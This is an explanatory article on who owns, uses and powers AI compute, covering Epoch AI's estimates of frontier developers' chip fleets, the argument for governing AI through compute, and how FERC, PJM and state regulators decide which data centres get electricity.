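# Who controls the electricity and compute behind AI, and how property and politics decide who gets them

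## What is an AI compute budget, and why does electricity limit it?

Advanced AI systems run on specialised chips that fill large industrial buildings and draw as much electricity as a city. Compute is the capacity of these chips to do calculations, measured by the number of chips or the number of arithmetic operations they perform. An AI compute budget is the compute a developer can use over a given period, which must be divided among running experiments, training new models and serving customers.

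The most capable models come from a few frontier developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their chips, mostly from hyperscalers, the companies with very large fleets of data centres (Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle). A developer therefore shares control of its compute budget with the owner of the chips, the utility that powers them, and the governments that license the data centres and the chip trade.

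### Chips, training and inference

An AI chip, often still called a GPU after the graphics processors it developed from, performs many simple multiplications at once. A data centre holds thousands of these chips, the networking that lets them work as one machine, and the equipment that powers and cools them.

Training is the stage in which a model learns from large amounts of data, and it takes more operations than any other single job. Inference means running a finished model to answer a user or carry out a task. One answer takes little compute, but popular products serve an enormous number of them. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) judged that inference already took most of the world's AI compute. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the inputs to AI, estimates in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) that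 only about half of OpenAI's compute went to inference in 2025. The rest went to R&D, which covers both experiments and training. The R&D share was higher in 2024.

Developers want more compute because it has reliably produced better models. Sastry and colleagues describe how basic measures of a model's performance improve smoothly as its developer increases compute, data and model size. After 2010, the compute used for notable models doubled about every six months, while compute per dollar doubled only about every two years. At those rates, compute grows sixteenfold in two years while compute per dollar only doubles, so developers had to spend about eight times as much on chips. Each additional chip also needs electricity.

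### From gigawatts to chips

Power is the rate at which a machine uses electricity, and energy is the amount it uses over time. Data centres are now sized in gigawatts (GW), a unit of power. A data centre that draws one gigawatt for a year uses 8.76 terawatt-hours (TWh) of energy, since a year has 8,760 hours.

OpenAI is the only frontier developer that has published its computing capacity in gigawatts (GW) over several years. *A business that scales with the value of intelligence*, by OpenAI's finance chief (Friar, 2026), gives 0.2 GW for 2023, 0.6 GW for 2024 and about 1.9 GW for 2025. Epoch AI treats these as year-end figures and notes that 1.9 GW would supply roughly 1.5 million average American homes.

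Converting gigawatts into computing power requires knowing which chips use the electricity. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) describes a method for OpenAI. OpenAI rents mostly Nvidia chips on contracts of several years, so Epoch AI assumes that each year's new capacity had the same mix of chip models as Nvidia's sales that year, after a short delay for installation. It then divides the new power by the wattage of each model, including servers, and converts the result into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s (a widely used chip of the 2022 generation) that would give the same computing power.

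| End of year | OpenAI's power (GW) | H100-equivalents (Epoch AI's median) | Kilowatts per H100-equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0.2 | 103,000 | 1.9 |
| 2024 | 0.6 | 386,000 | 1.6 |
| 2025 | 1.9 | 1,743,000 | 1.1 |

The last column is calculated by division, and its 2023 value is imprecise because OpenAI rounded its figures to the nearest tenth of a gigawatt. Computing power still clearly grew faster than electricity use, about 17 times against 9.5 times in two years, because newer chips do more work per watt. A gigawatt therefore sets a firm limit on how much hardware can run, but more efficient chips can do more computing within it.

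The 2025 estimate has a 90 percent interval of 1.25 to 2.19 million H100-equivalents. Much of the uncertainty is about what OpenAI's gigawatt figure covers. Epoch AI gives nine-to-one odds that it covers only the computing equipment. If it also covers cooling and other overheads, the fleet was smaller, at just over a million. A separate estimate based on OpenAI's reported cloud spending was 1.64 million, which supports the higher reading. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute (yet)* put the world's working total at about 16 million, so OpenAI had access to roughly a ninth of it.

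How much computing such a fleet could do in 90 days depends on how fast its chips run in practice. An H100 can perform at most 1,979 trillion operations a second at 8-bit precision, a coarse number format that suits AI work. Real jobs reach only part of that peak. Epoch AI does not estimate the share, so the 30 percent used below is an assumption.

- Peak rate of the fleet: 1.743 million × 1.979 × 10¹⁵ = 3.45 × 10²¹ operations per second
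- Seconds in 90 days: 7.78 × 10⁶
- Operations in 90 days at 30 percent utilisation: about 8 × 10²⁷

OpenAI has never published how much compute it used to train GPT-4, its leading model of 2023, but outside estimates put it at about 2 × 10²⁵ operations. On that estimate, the whole fleet could do 400 such training runs in a quarter. But half of the fleet was busy with inference, and training at 16-bit precision runs at about half the speed, which together cut the number to about 100. The fleet is still very large by the standards of a few years ago. When Sastry and colleagues wrote in early 2024, no publicly known model had reached 10²⁶ operations, the threshold at which a US executive order then required developers to report a training run. On the same assumption of 30 percent, OpenAI's whole fleet at the end of 2025 would pass that threshold in about 27 hours.

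### A small bill and a hard limit

If all 1.9 GW of computing equipment ran at full power for a year, it would use 16.6 TWh. At an assumed price of $60 per megawatt-hour, that electricity would cost about $1 billion. Cooling and other overheads multiply the energy use by 1.1 to 1.7, so the full bill might reach $1.7 billion.

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified in May 2026 that the company expected to spend $50 billion on computing power that year, according to The Standard's *OpenAI projects US$50 billion spending on computing power this year, Brockman says* (2026). The comparison is slightly unfair because the fleet has grown during 2026. But even a fleet three times as large, running all year with the worst overheads in that range, would use only about $5 billion of electricity, a tenth of that spending. Electricity is also a small part of the price of renting a single chip. An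 H100-equivalent at 1.1 kilowatts uses less than seven cents of electricity an hour, while renting an H100 cost a little over $2 an hour in 2024. If the price of electricity doubled, the rental would cost about 3 percent more.

The revenue at stake is even larger. By Friar's figures, OpenAI's annualised revenue was $2 billion in 2023 and over $20 billion in 2025. That is about $10 billion per gigawatt in both years, while a gigawatt-year of electricity costs around $0.5 billion at the price assumed here. Friar argues that more compute would have brought in customers faster. But revenue also pays for compute, so their growing together doesn't show which caused the other, and she speaks for a company with an interest in the claim. Still, a developer that believes her will pay far more than the usual price to get electricity a year sooner.

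AI companies often can't buy the electricity they need, because a site can run only as many chips as its grid connection or its own power plant will support, and new supply takes years to build. Mint's *OpenAI’s Planned Cloud Spending Hits $750 Billion as Computing Efforts Ramp Up* reported that OpenAI had bought land for a planned data centre in Effingham County, Georgia, and paid the utility, Georgia Power, a "meaningful amount" to reserve 3.2 GW. The power will arrive between 2028 and 2032. Chips can be installed much faster. CoreWeave, a cloud company that rents them out, once needed about three months to install new hardware but only weeks by late 2025, according to Epoch AI.

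So the shortage is of permission and grid connections at a particular place by a particular date. Announced capacity can therefore mislead, because it may include contracts that give a developer a place in line for future capacity but don't run any chips today. The Decoder's *OpenAI says it hit its 10 gigawatt compute goal* reported that OpenAI had reached its US target years early, but the ten gigawatts are largely contracts, and three of those gigawatts dated from the previous 90 days.

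Electricity is not always the bottleneck. Sastry and colleagues found in 2024 that companies with multibillion-dollar budgets waited months or years for large orders of chips. The price of electricity can also matter. The Decoder also reported that OpenAI had paused a project in the United Kingdom because energy there cost too much. Price seems to matter most when a developer is choosing between sites, and much less when the choice is between a connection and none. Better software also lets developers do more with the same power supply. OpenAI's *Building abundant intelligence* (2026) claims that one of its models helped cut the cost of serving users by 20 percent, which frees capacity without new power lines.

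### Rights over a scarce thing

Lawyers often describe property as a bundle of separable rights to use a thing, exclude others from it, earn from it and transfer it. With compute, different parties usually hold different rights. When OpenAI rents a cluster from a cloud company, for example, it can use the chips for a set period, while the cloud company earns the rent and keeps the right to sell the machines.

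A company can also earn revenue from chips it may not control. Microsoft has long run OpenAI's models on its own chips for its own customers, and until 2026 OpenAI booked a fifth of that revenue. Epoch AI points out that OpenAI may have had no power to move those chips to research. A renegotiation in April 2026 ended OpenAI's share of the revenue without moving the chips.

No contract covers every case. For example, a heatwave might force a data centre to cut its power by a tenth when the leases don't specify whose work should stop. Residual control is the right to decide how an asset is used in cases that law and contract leave open, and it normally belongs to the owner. It may be worth far more in a shortage than in a quiet year. Laws can limit it, for instance by specifying whom the owner must cut off first, and a tenant with enough bargaining power can get more cases written into the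 lease.

A utility or a planning board can stop the chips from running even if it owns none of them. Who gets compute therefore depends on how each of these parties allocates what it controls. They do this in four main ways.

- **Price** gives the thing to whoever pays most. Cloud companies rent out chips largely on this basis.
- **A queue** gives it to whoever applied first and can afford to wait. Interconnection, the process of approval, study and construction that joins a large new customer to the grid, often works like this.
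- **An official decision** gives it to whoever meets a rule or persuades an authority. US export controls on advanced chips are of this kind.
- **A vote** leaves it to an electorate or its representatives, who may refuse a data centre whatever the developer offers.

Most projects pass through several of these. In Georgia, OpenAI has paid to reserve power but still has to wait for it, and its executives have been meeting local and state officials. A developer that can outbid everyone for chips may still be far back in the queue for power and lack support on the county commission.

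### Why compute is easier to govern than data or algorithms

If so many parties can withhold compute, a government could do so deliberately to steer AI. Sastry and colleagues made the fullest early case for this. The nineteen of them came from universities, policy institutes and OpenAI, and not all of them endorsed every claim in the paper. Their core argument compares compute with the other technical inputs to AI, data and algorithms, and rests on four properties of compute.

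Compute is detectable because a large cluster needs a big building, heavy cooling and a great deal of power, whereas an algorithm has no comparable physical presence. The evidence for this has grown stronger since the paper appeared. The paper described AI supercomputers that drew "up to dozens of megawatts", while the Georgia site is to draw more than 3,000 megawatts. An inspector who detects a data centre still needs the operator's help to learn what its chips are doing.

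Compute is also excludable, because whoever physically holds a chip can stop others from using it, by unplugging it if necessary. Two users cannot use the same chip-hour. By contrast, anyone can download and use a published algorithm, and nobody can take it back.

The third property is that compute is quantifiable, because chips can be counted and each chip model has a known speed. Outsiders may still lack an exact count. Epoch AI's estimate for Google DeepMind at the end of 2025, for example, ranges from 1.0 to 2.5 million H100-equivalents. A regulator with the power to demand records could get a much more precise figure.

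Finally, a few companies dominate the supply chain for AI chips, so governments can intervene at a few points. *Compute is a Strategic Resource*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, puts Nvidia's share of the AI chip market at 80 to 95 percent. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes about 90 percent of the most advanced logic chips and depends on lithography machines made only by the Dutch company ASML.

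Sastry and colleagues conclude from these properties that a government could use compute to see who is developing advanced AI, shift resources towards some uses or users and away from others, and enforce rules by cutting off those who break them.

The main objection to controlling AI through compute is that a given level of ability needs less compute every year. IAPS notes that DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model of late 2024, matched GPT-4 at roughly a tenth of the training cost. Compute controls are therefore a poor way to keep an existing ability out of reach for long. They work better at the frontier, because developers tend to use the savings to train larger models, and the largest models still need the largest clusters. Sastry and colleagues accept most of this and add that small specialised models can be dangerous while using little compute. Training spread over many small sites would also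 be harder to detect.

The paper also warns that the properties that let a legitimate authority restrain a reckless developer would serve an abusive authority equally well. Central control over compute could entrench existing inequalities and help a government suppress dissent, and powerful companies might capture the regulator and use it against their rivals. Attackers would also target any mechanism for switching chips off remotely. The paper proposes safeguards, such as exempting small-scale computing and putting procedural limits on every control. It describes control over computation in 2024 as "fairly widely distributed", but acknowledges in a footnote that the supply of chips and large data centres was already extremely concentrated.

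## Who owns AI compute, and who uses it?

Epoch AI estimates that the five hyperscalers owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. Google held about 5 million H100-equivalents, roughly a quarter of the total, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Its lead comes from the TPU, a chip it designs for its own data centres, which accounts for almost 4 million of the 5 million.

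OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading frontier developers, rent nearly all the chips they use, so a list of chip owners leaves them out. Measuring who uses compute therefore requires a separate count.

### How the ownership estimates work

Companies rarely publish how many chips they buy, so Epoch AI estimates how many each maker has sold, mainly from its revenue and average prices, and then divides them among the buyers. The custom chips are easy to assign because, through 2025, Google kept all its TPUs and Amazon kept all its Trainium chips, though both rented them out. Nvidia's chips, which make up most of the world's AI compute, are harder to assign.

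Nvidia reports that about half of its data-centre revenue comes from the largest cloud companies, but it doesn't publish each company's share. Epoch AI takes estimates of those shares from financial analysts and checks them against the buyers' capital spending. For example, analysts put Meta's 2024 share at about 11 percent. If that share had stayed the same in 2025, the proportion of Meta's capital spending that went to Nvidia would have fallen during an AI building boom. Epoch AI found that implausible and raised its estimate of Meta's 2025 share to about 13 percent.

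Hyperscalers' share of revenue also slightly understates their share of chips, because the largest buyers pay less per chip. If hyperscalers make up a fraction *h* of the market and receive a discount *d*, each dollar they spend buys (1 − *hd*)/(1 − *d*) times as many chips as the average dollar. If *h* is one half and *d* is between 5 and 10 percent, correcting for the discount raises their chip counts by 3 to 6 percent.

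Part of the method can be checked against CoreWeave, the largest of the neoclouds, which are newer cloud companies that specialise in AI. Epoch AI uses CoreWeave's published power capacity to estimate that its working fleet was equivalent to about 781,000 H100s at the end of 2025. At typical rental prices, that fleet would have earned about $4.9 billion that year, close to the $5.1 billion CoreWeave reported. This supports the conversion from power to chips, but it doesn't test the division of Nvidia's sales among the hyperscalers, which is based on weaker evidence.

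An earlier edition of Epoch AI's estimate put the five companies' share of the world's compute at about two-thirds, up from about 60 percent. Epoch AI has since revised that share by four or five points, which is large compared with the reported rise of eight points, though the share rises in both editions. The rise may be slowing, since Nvidia said that other customers led its growth in the quarter ending January 2026.

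The estimates count a chip once its maker has booked the sale, so some were still in transit or waiting for installation. They leave out Nvidia's unsold stock and the smaller custom-chip programmes at Meta and Microsoft. Smuggling is another gap, since between 300,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents may have reached China illegally in 2024 and 2025. Most of those chips seem to have passed through server assemblers and small Asian cloud companies, so they barely affect the hyperscalers' share.

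H100-equivalents compare chips by their peak arithmetic speed, but serving users also depends on memory and on the connections between chips. Epoch AI's index of the world's capacity for agentic inference, in which a model carries out long tasks, grew 4.6-fold in a year, while peak arithmetic grew 2.6-fold. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips supplied about 73 percent of that inference capacity in mid-2026 but only half of the arithmetic, according to a Russian news report on the index, *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026). Two companies with the same number of H100-equivalents could therefore serve very different numbers of users. The inference index is also approximate. In a test with a real model, one of the newest Blackwell chips reached about half of its predicted output.

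### The five largest frontier users

Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) counts the compute available to a developer for research, training and inference, whoever owns the chips. The figures are for December 2025. The data cover only US developers so far, but these five probably had more compute than any other AI developers in the world.

| Developer | Median (H100-equivalents) | 90 percent interval | Main source of chips |
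|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | Rented, chiefly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | Google's fleet |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | Rented, chiefly from Amazon and Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | Meta's fleet |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | SpaceX's fleet |
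| Sum of medians | 6,127,000 | | |

The quality of the evidence varies widely. SpaceXAI's interval is narrow because nearly all its chips were in two data centres near Memphis, Colossus 1 and 2, which SpaceX describes in its financial filings. A separate run of the model in Epoch AI's documentation gives a slightly higher median of 635,000. OpenAI published its own power capacity. The main source for Anthropic is a memo in which OpenAI told its investors that Anthropic had 1.4 GW.

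The memo comes from a competitor, which makes it a questionable source, and its estimate is hard to reconcile with reported spending. The memo puts Anthropic's power at about three-quarters of OpenAI's, but Anthropic reportedly spent only 42 percent as much on cloud computing in 2025. Cheaper chips and rapid growth late in the year could explain the gap. A single Amazon campus in Indiana, built for Anthropic, held about 470,000 H100-equivalents, which is physical evidence of a large fleet. OpenAI almost certainly had more compute than Anthropic, but it is much less clear whether OpenAI had more than Google DeepMind.

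### Why a parent's fleet is not its laboratory's budget

Google owned nearly three times as much compute as OpenAI used, but its AI laboratory may have had less than OpenAI. Epoch AI estimates the laboratory's compute from Google's total in four steps.

- Google owned about 4.98 million H100-equivalents, of which about 69 percent, or 3.42 million, were up and running.
- Half of the running fleet served Google Cloud. This half includes chips rented to outside customers such as Anthropic, but also much of the work of running DeepMind's Gemini models for businesses. Epoch AI assigns 35 percent of it to DeepMind.
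- The other half served Google's own products and research, and Epoch AI assigns 57 percent of it to DeepMind.
- DeepMind's share of the running fleet was therefore 0.5 × 0.35 + 0.5 × 0.57 = 0.46, which gives about 1.58 million.

Google's finance chief supplied the even split between Cloud and everything else. The 35 and 57 percent figures are informed guesses, and DeepMind's overall share could plausibly be anywhere from a third to two-thirds. The research firm SemiAnalysis attributed about 40 percent of Google's whole capacity to training at DeepMind, which suggests a share towards the upper end of that range once inference is included.

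Meta owned 2.31 million H100-equivalents, of which about 1.72 million were running. Epoch AI assigns roughly half of the running compute to Meta Superintelligence Labs and adds a small amount of rented compute. Meta used most of the rest to choose which posts and advertisements to show people. By these median estimates, Meta's core business used about 0.8 million H100-equivalents, more than SpaceXAI's entire fleet.

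A parent company can move some of this compute to its laboratory. Meta, for example, could take chips away from advertising and accept lower revenue. Google has less freedom to move chips that its cloud customers have already leased.

### The frontier developers' share

If Google's 4.98 million H100-equivalents were a quarter of the world's compute, the total was about 20 million, and the five developers used 31 percent of it. Adding the developers' median estimates doesn't double-count the chips Google rents to Anthropic, because Epoch AI excludes them from DeepMind's figure. But the world total counts chips sold, while the developers' figures count chips in operation.

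With a one-quarter delay between sale and operation, about 16 million were running, and the five developers' share rises to 38 percent. With a two-quarter delay, only about 12 million were running, and the share would be 51 percent. That is too high, because slower installation would also shrink the running fleets of Google and Meta. If 55 percent of Google's fleet and 62 percent of Meta's were running, as in Epoch AI's low estimates, the five developers' sum falls to about 5.6 million, or 47 percent of the total.

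These results agree with Epoch AI's May 2026 finding that the five developers probably used less than half of the world's AI compute, but they aren't an independent check because they use much of the same data. If the errors in the individual estimates are unrelated to one another, the five developers' total has a 90 percent interval of roughly 5.2 to 7.5 million, or between a third and just under half of the 16 million.

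Nobody has a full breakdown of the rest. Epoch AI suggests it goes to smaller developers of language models, to companies running models that anyone can download, and to AI for images, video, biology, robotics and recommendations. Cloud companies also use some of it to run OpenAI's and Anthropic's models for their own customers, a use that may account for up to 5 percent of the world total.

The frontier developers' share of AI compute is growing. Epoch AI's estimates for the same five developers at the end of 2024 add up to 1.47 million, so their combined compute grew about 4.2 times in 2025, while the world's stock roughly tripled. Measured against chips sold, their share rose from about 22 to 31 percent. The exact rise is uncertain because the 2024 figures for DeepMind and Meta are little better than guesses.

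Epoch AI illustrates where this could lead with a simple example. Suppose OpenAI and Anthropic together have 20 percent of the world's compute and quadruple it every year while the world's stock triples. After five years their share would be 0.20 × (4/3)⁵, or about 84 percent. The world's stock has since grown more slowly, by the 2.6 times a year mentioned above. If the two companies still quadrupled their compute every year, they would pass 80 percent in a little over three years. Josh You, in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, finds that the computing power of chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, so the world's stock looks unlikely to triple annually again without a new surge in sales.

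They will probably not keep quadrupling for that long. OpenAI internally forecasts a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts in 2027. If that means 12 GW, its power capacity would grow 2.5-fold a year, down from threefold. Other customers also hold long contracts for much of the existing compute, and buying them out is expensive. Once the leading developers use most of the world's chips, their compute can grow only as fast as the world's total. Epoch AI calculates that fourfold growth would then require AI capital spending to more than double every year, starting from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027.

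### Private and public owners

Governments and universities once owned most of the largest AI machines. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz et al., 2025) found that the private share of total computing performance in its dataset rose from less than 40 percent in 2019 to about 80 percent in 2025, while the public share fell from about 60 to about 15 percent. The remaining systems had owners from both sectors, or were private projects that got more than a quarter of their funding from a government. The true shift may have been larger, because companies publish less about their machines than public bodies do. Public bodies can still rent private compute through the cloud.

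Those figures date from April 2025, but the chip-ownership data allow a rough check for the end of that year. The hyperscalers held 71 percent, CoreWeave about 4 percent and xAI about 3 percent, so seven companies owned about 78 percent of the world's AI compute. Public bodies owned at most the remaining 22 percent, and probably far less, because that remainder also includes the chips of dozens of smaller cloud companies and of Chinese companies.

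GZERO Media's *AI is global, but its powerhouses aren’t* reports an estimate by the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, that the number of state-backed AI projects outside the United States and China grew fivefold between 2024 and 2025. But Epoch AI finds that companies, not governments, appear to own most of what Nvidia calls "sovereign AI", projects that non-US governments support for national reasons. These projects accounted for about 15 percent of Nvidia's AI sales in 2025.

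### Who owns the buildings and the power

The owner of a chip may own neither the building that houses it nor the source of its electricity. Oracle says the "vast majority" of its capital spending goes on equipment, while it leases its land, buildings and power. It pays nothing on those leases until the landlord delivers a finished data centre.

OpenAI uses the compute at the Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, but according to Epoch AI it has no known stake in the campus. Oracle buys the chips, and the developer Crusoe and the investment firm Blue Owl own or co-own the site. By March 2026, the campus held about 510,000 H100-equivalents. At its planned Georgia site, by contrast, OpenAI owns the land but not the power supply.

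Owning a building or a power plant gives a company some control over whether AI chips can run and who gets the site when a lease ends. This control is most valuable where power is scarce. It doesn't usually extend to which model the chips train.

The chip-ownership data don't capture this layer, because Epoch AI assigns each fleet to a company informally, even where outside investors own part of a data centre or lenders hold the chips as collateral. A separate catalogue, Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, covered an estimated 44 percent of global AI compute across 86 sites in September 2026. It didn't identify the buildings that house the rest, or their landlords and electricity suppliers.

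### Concentration and control

Ownership of AI compute is concentrated. The largest owner held a quarter of the world's compute. An Oxford University count that uses a different measure found that nine companies control about 70 percent of the market for AI computing hubs, according to GZERO Media. Use by frontier developers is less concentrated. OpenAI, probably the largest frontier user, had about a ninth of the compute that was running.

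The two shares overlap because a chip that Microsoft leases to OpenAI counts as Microsoft's property in one dataset and as OpenAI's compute in the other. OpenAI and Anthropic together used 2.93 million H100-equivalents, or 18 percent of the estimated 16 million in operation. If hyperscalers owned all 2.93 million, and if their 71 percent share of chips sold also held for chips in operation, they would own another 53 percent of the world's compute that neither company used. But other cloud customers lease part of that 53 percent, and the public data don't show how much. An owner who has leased out a chip may be unable to redirect it until the lease ends.

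Even Google, the largest owner, seems to have little compute to spare. According to Epoch AI, it agreed to pay SpaceX $920 million a month, from October 2026, for 110,000 GPUs. Google may have wanted Nvidia chips in particular, which many cloud customers prefer to TPUs, but it would have had less reason to pay so much if many of its own chips were idle.

The roles of owner and user are also shifting. xAI built Colossus 1 for its own use. SpaceX later bought xAI, and in May 2026 it agreed to rent the whole data centre to Anthropic. Anthropic has also ordered $21 billion of TPUs to own outright. Epoch AI expects about 600,000 of them to arrive in 2026, which would be about 1.4 million H100-equivalents, more than all the compute Anthropic used at the end of 2025. Klein (2026) writes in *The Changing Shape of the U.S. AI Capex Boom* that "the labs are becoming hyperscalers". Anthropic would have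 residual control over the chips it owns, but would still need a site and electricity to run them.

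## Who decides which data centres get electricity?

In the United States, the decision to supply a data centre with electricity is divided among local governments, utilities, state commissions, regional grid operators and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC). PJM Interconnection, the largest grid operator, is the clearest example of how their powers fit together and conflict. It runs the high-voltage network and wholesale electricity markets across 13 states, a region of 67 million people, according to The Business Times' *Biggest US power grid proposes plan to regulators to cut wait times*. FERC's *Order Instituting Proceeding Under Section 206 of the Federal Power Act* (2026) reports that PJM expects its peak demand to grow by 32 GW between 2024 and 2030, with data centres accounting for 30 GW of that growth. The order also describes in detail how PJM handles new customers.

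### One 500-megawatt project, step by step

Suppose a developer wants to build a 500-megawatt (MW) data centre in PJM's territory. If all the power went to computing equipment that used 1.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, as OpenAI's fleet did in 2025, the data centre could run about 450,000 H100-equivalents.

1. The developer finds land near a high-voltage line and buys it or pays for an option to buy it. The local government decides whether zoning allows a data centre there, and in some places voters do. Control of the land keeps rivals off one of the few parcels close to a strong line.
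2. It asks the local utility for service. PJM leaves these requests to the utilities that own the lines. The utility records the size and date of the request, and an earlier date usually means an earlier study.
3. The utility studies whether its lines and substations can carry another 500 MW, and PJM checks the effect on the wider network. The developer learns which upgrades it needs, what they will probably cost and how long they will take.
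4. The project now holds a place in the queue. Later studies normally treat earlier projects as if they were already running. If the local network had 600 MW to spare, the next applicant for 500 MW will find only 100 MW and may have to wait for a new line.
5. The utility builds the upgrades. State authorities approve the routes of new lines, sometimes with compulsory purchase of land. The developer gains capacity that suits its own schedule, while other customers in the utility's area may share the cost.
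6. The developer signs a supply contract on terms that the state commission regulates. State law determines whether it must buy from the local utility or may choose another supplier. The supplier has to secure enough power-plant capacity for the project's peak demand, and no other customer can rely on that same capacity.
7. The utility connects the site. Many data centres start well below their full demand and grow into it over time. With ordinary "firm" service, the site now ranks alongside older customers, and a later project that accepted interruptible service will lose power before it does.

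Utilities in PJM handle the middle steps differently. PJM's tariff, the federally approved rulebook of its prices and terms, had no special study rules for very large customers when FERC reviewed it in June 2026. FERC worried that developers couldn't tell how long a study would take or how the utility would choose the upgrades.

### Federal, state and Texan authority

The Federal Power Act gives FERC authority over wholesale electricity sales and interstate transmission. States regulate retail sales, local distribution lines, power plants and the siting of data centres. Most data centres buy electricity at retail, so the utility that serves them is usually the transmission customer. FERC therefore influences data centres indirectly, through the terms on which utilities get transmission service for them.

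FERC claims exclusive authority over the study of that transmission service, reasoning that the study determines which upgrades the network needs and that the cost of those upgrades ends up in federally regulated transmission rates. In the same order, it left the states in charge of the terms of retail sales, the choice of companies that may sell at retail, and the siting and construction of the data centre. FERC must also ensure that the rules it oversees are "just and reasonable" and don't unduly favour one customer over another.

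Texas is different because its main grid lies within the state and has few links to its neighbours. Wholesale sales on that grid don't count as interstate commerce, so the state regulates both wholesale and retail sales. The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT) runs the grid under state supervision.

FERC's 2026 orders on large loads also don't apply where utilities still operate their own transmission lines, as they do in much of the Southeast and Northwest, according to National Law Review (2026). OpenAI's planned site in Georgia is in one of these areas, so Georgia Power and the state's regulators have far more say over its connection than any regional grid operator.

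### FERC, PJM and the shortage of power plants

By 2025, connecting to PJM took so long that data-centre developers had begun looking for sites beside power plants. There, a data centre could take electricity directly from the plant and use the public grid only for the rest. PJM had no clear rules for this arrangement, known as co-location, and in December 2025 FERC ordered it to write some.

The order lets a co-located data centre choose how much to rely on the grid. Perkins Coie's *FERC Orders PJM To Revise Tariff To Accommodate Co-Located Load Arrangement* (2026) gives the example of a 1,000 MW data centre beside 900 MW of generation. It could buy 100 MW of firm service, and PJM would plan transmission and power-plant capacity for only that 100 MW. In exchange, the data centre must limit what it draws from the grid, even if its own power plant fails. Other options let it take power when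 the grid has some to spare, either permanently or until the utility finishes upgrades.

All co-located customers, including data centres, must pay for grid services such as the second-by-second balancing of supply and demand, even when they draw no energy, according to Mondaq's *FERC Directs PJM To Facilitate Faster Integration Of Large Electric Loads*. If a power plant switches from serving the whole region to serving a data centre, the plant must pay for any grid upgrades needed as a result, as Jones Day's *FERC Issues Anticipated Order On Data Center Co-Location In PJM Region* (2026) explains.

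On 18 June 2026, FERC issued six orders on large customers that don't sit beside a power plant, one for each regional grid operator under its jurisdiction. The orders required the operators to justify their existing rules or propose new ones. FERC suggested defining a large load as a new commercial or industrial customer at a single site with peak demand of at least 50 MW, connected at more than 69 kilovolts. It also suggested limiting a study to no more than 60 to 90 days. Foley & Lardner's *FERC Issues Six Tailored “Show Cause” Orders to Accelerate Large Load Interconnection* notes that the orders themselves changed no tariff. But one commissioner, David LaCerte, said that FERC would dictate the solutions if the grid operators failed to find them, Howland reported in *6 takeaways from FERC’s data center interconnection decision* (2026).

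Faster studies can't create power plants, however. PJM holds capacity auctions, in which it pays plants in advance to be available in a future year, and it failed to secure enough capacity in the last two. The July 2026 auction, for the year starting in mid-2028, fell 6,831 MW short of what PJM needs for reliability, nearly fourteen times the demand of the 500 MW project.

PJM responded with a plan to ration power, under which the largest new customers would need to bring new generating capacity, have PJM buy capacity for them, or accept possible cuts when the region was short of power, according to Data Center Frontier's *PJM’s New Data Center Power Equation*. On 9 October, FERC rejected most of the plan. It found that PJM's rules for cutting off customers who lacked matching generation intruded on state authority and might be discriminatory, according to Howland's *FERC rejects most of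 PJM’s large load interconnection plan* (2026).

FERC let PJM create a registry of large customers. But PJM can't single out new data centres to lose power before homes and hospitals, according to Fox 32 Chicago's *Feds reject parts of plan aimed at protecting Chicago electricity customers*. FERC commissioner David Rosner thought data centres without critical functions should lose power first in an emergency, but he wanted state regulators to write that rule. PJM's states could now adopt 13 different rules for a shortage that affects the whole region. If they do, developers will have a reason to favour the states that protect data centres best.

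PJM tried again on 16 November with a proposal to study new power plants and new large customers together. PJM says this would cut the study time from two years to 12 months and show more precisely which upgrades data centres make necessary. The Data Center Coalition, a trade group, had warned PJM in October that a combined process might cause longer delays. Even if FERC agrees, PJM does not expect to start taking applications for the first combined study until late November 2027, according to The Vanguard USA's *PJM Files Fast Energization Plan for Large Loads at FERC*, so a 12-month study would end in late 2028.

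The November proposal also includes a narrower form of interruptible service than the plan FERC rejected. Customers would choose it to connect sooner, and would have to show they could cut their demand within five minutes of an instruction. Holland & Knight's *RTOs/ISOs Answer FERC's Large-Load Orders* (2026) reports that a first failure would bring a 120-day suspension and a second would end the service. The other five grid operators have also filed proposals, which differ most on who pays for upgrades, when customers may lose power and whether they must bring their own supply.

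### Why the queue fills with projects nobody will build

Large customers in Texas have asked to connect about 474 GW of demand to the grid, nearly three times PJM's record summer peak of 165 GW. If they all ran at full power all year, they would use about 4,150 TWh, roughly as much electricity as the United States consumed in 2024, so these projects can't all be built.

A developer that needs one site has good reason to apply for several, because it doesn't know which utility will connect it first. Other developers apply without a customer, hoping to sell the site once it has a place in the queue. In both cases, a place in the queue works like a financial option, because it costs little to hold and the holder can abandon it if something better turns up.

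The option can be cheap in the Southwest Power Pool (SPP), which runs the grid across much of the Great Plains. SPP charges a $10,000 application fee and requires deposits of up to $300,000 for its main studies. The local transmission owner may ask for another $25,000. A 500 MW project might therefore put down $335,000. The same project would bring in that much revenue in about 35 minutes at the rate OpenAI reported for 2025, which was $10 billion a year per gigawatt.

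A year's revenue from a 500 MW data centre would be about $5 billion. If an extra application raises the developer's chance of getting power a year early by one percentage point, it adds $50 million in expected revenue. Even if only 1 percent of that were profit, the developer would gain more than it spent on the application. If it applies for the full 500 MW in five places, the queues will contain 2,500 MW of demand for one 500 MW project.

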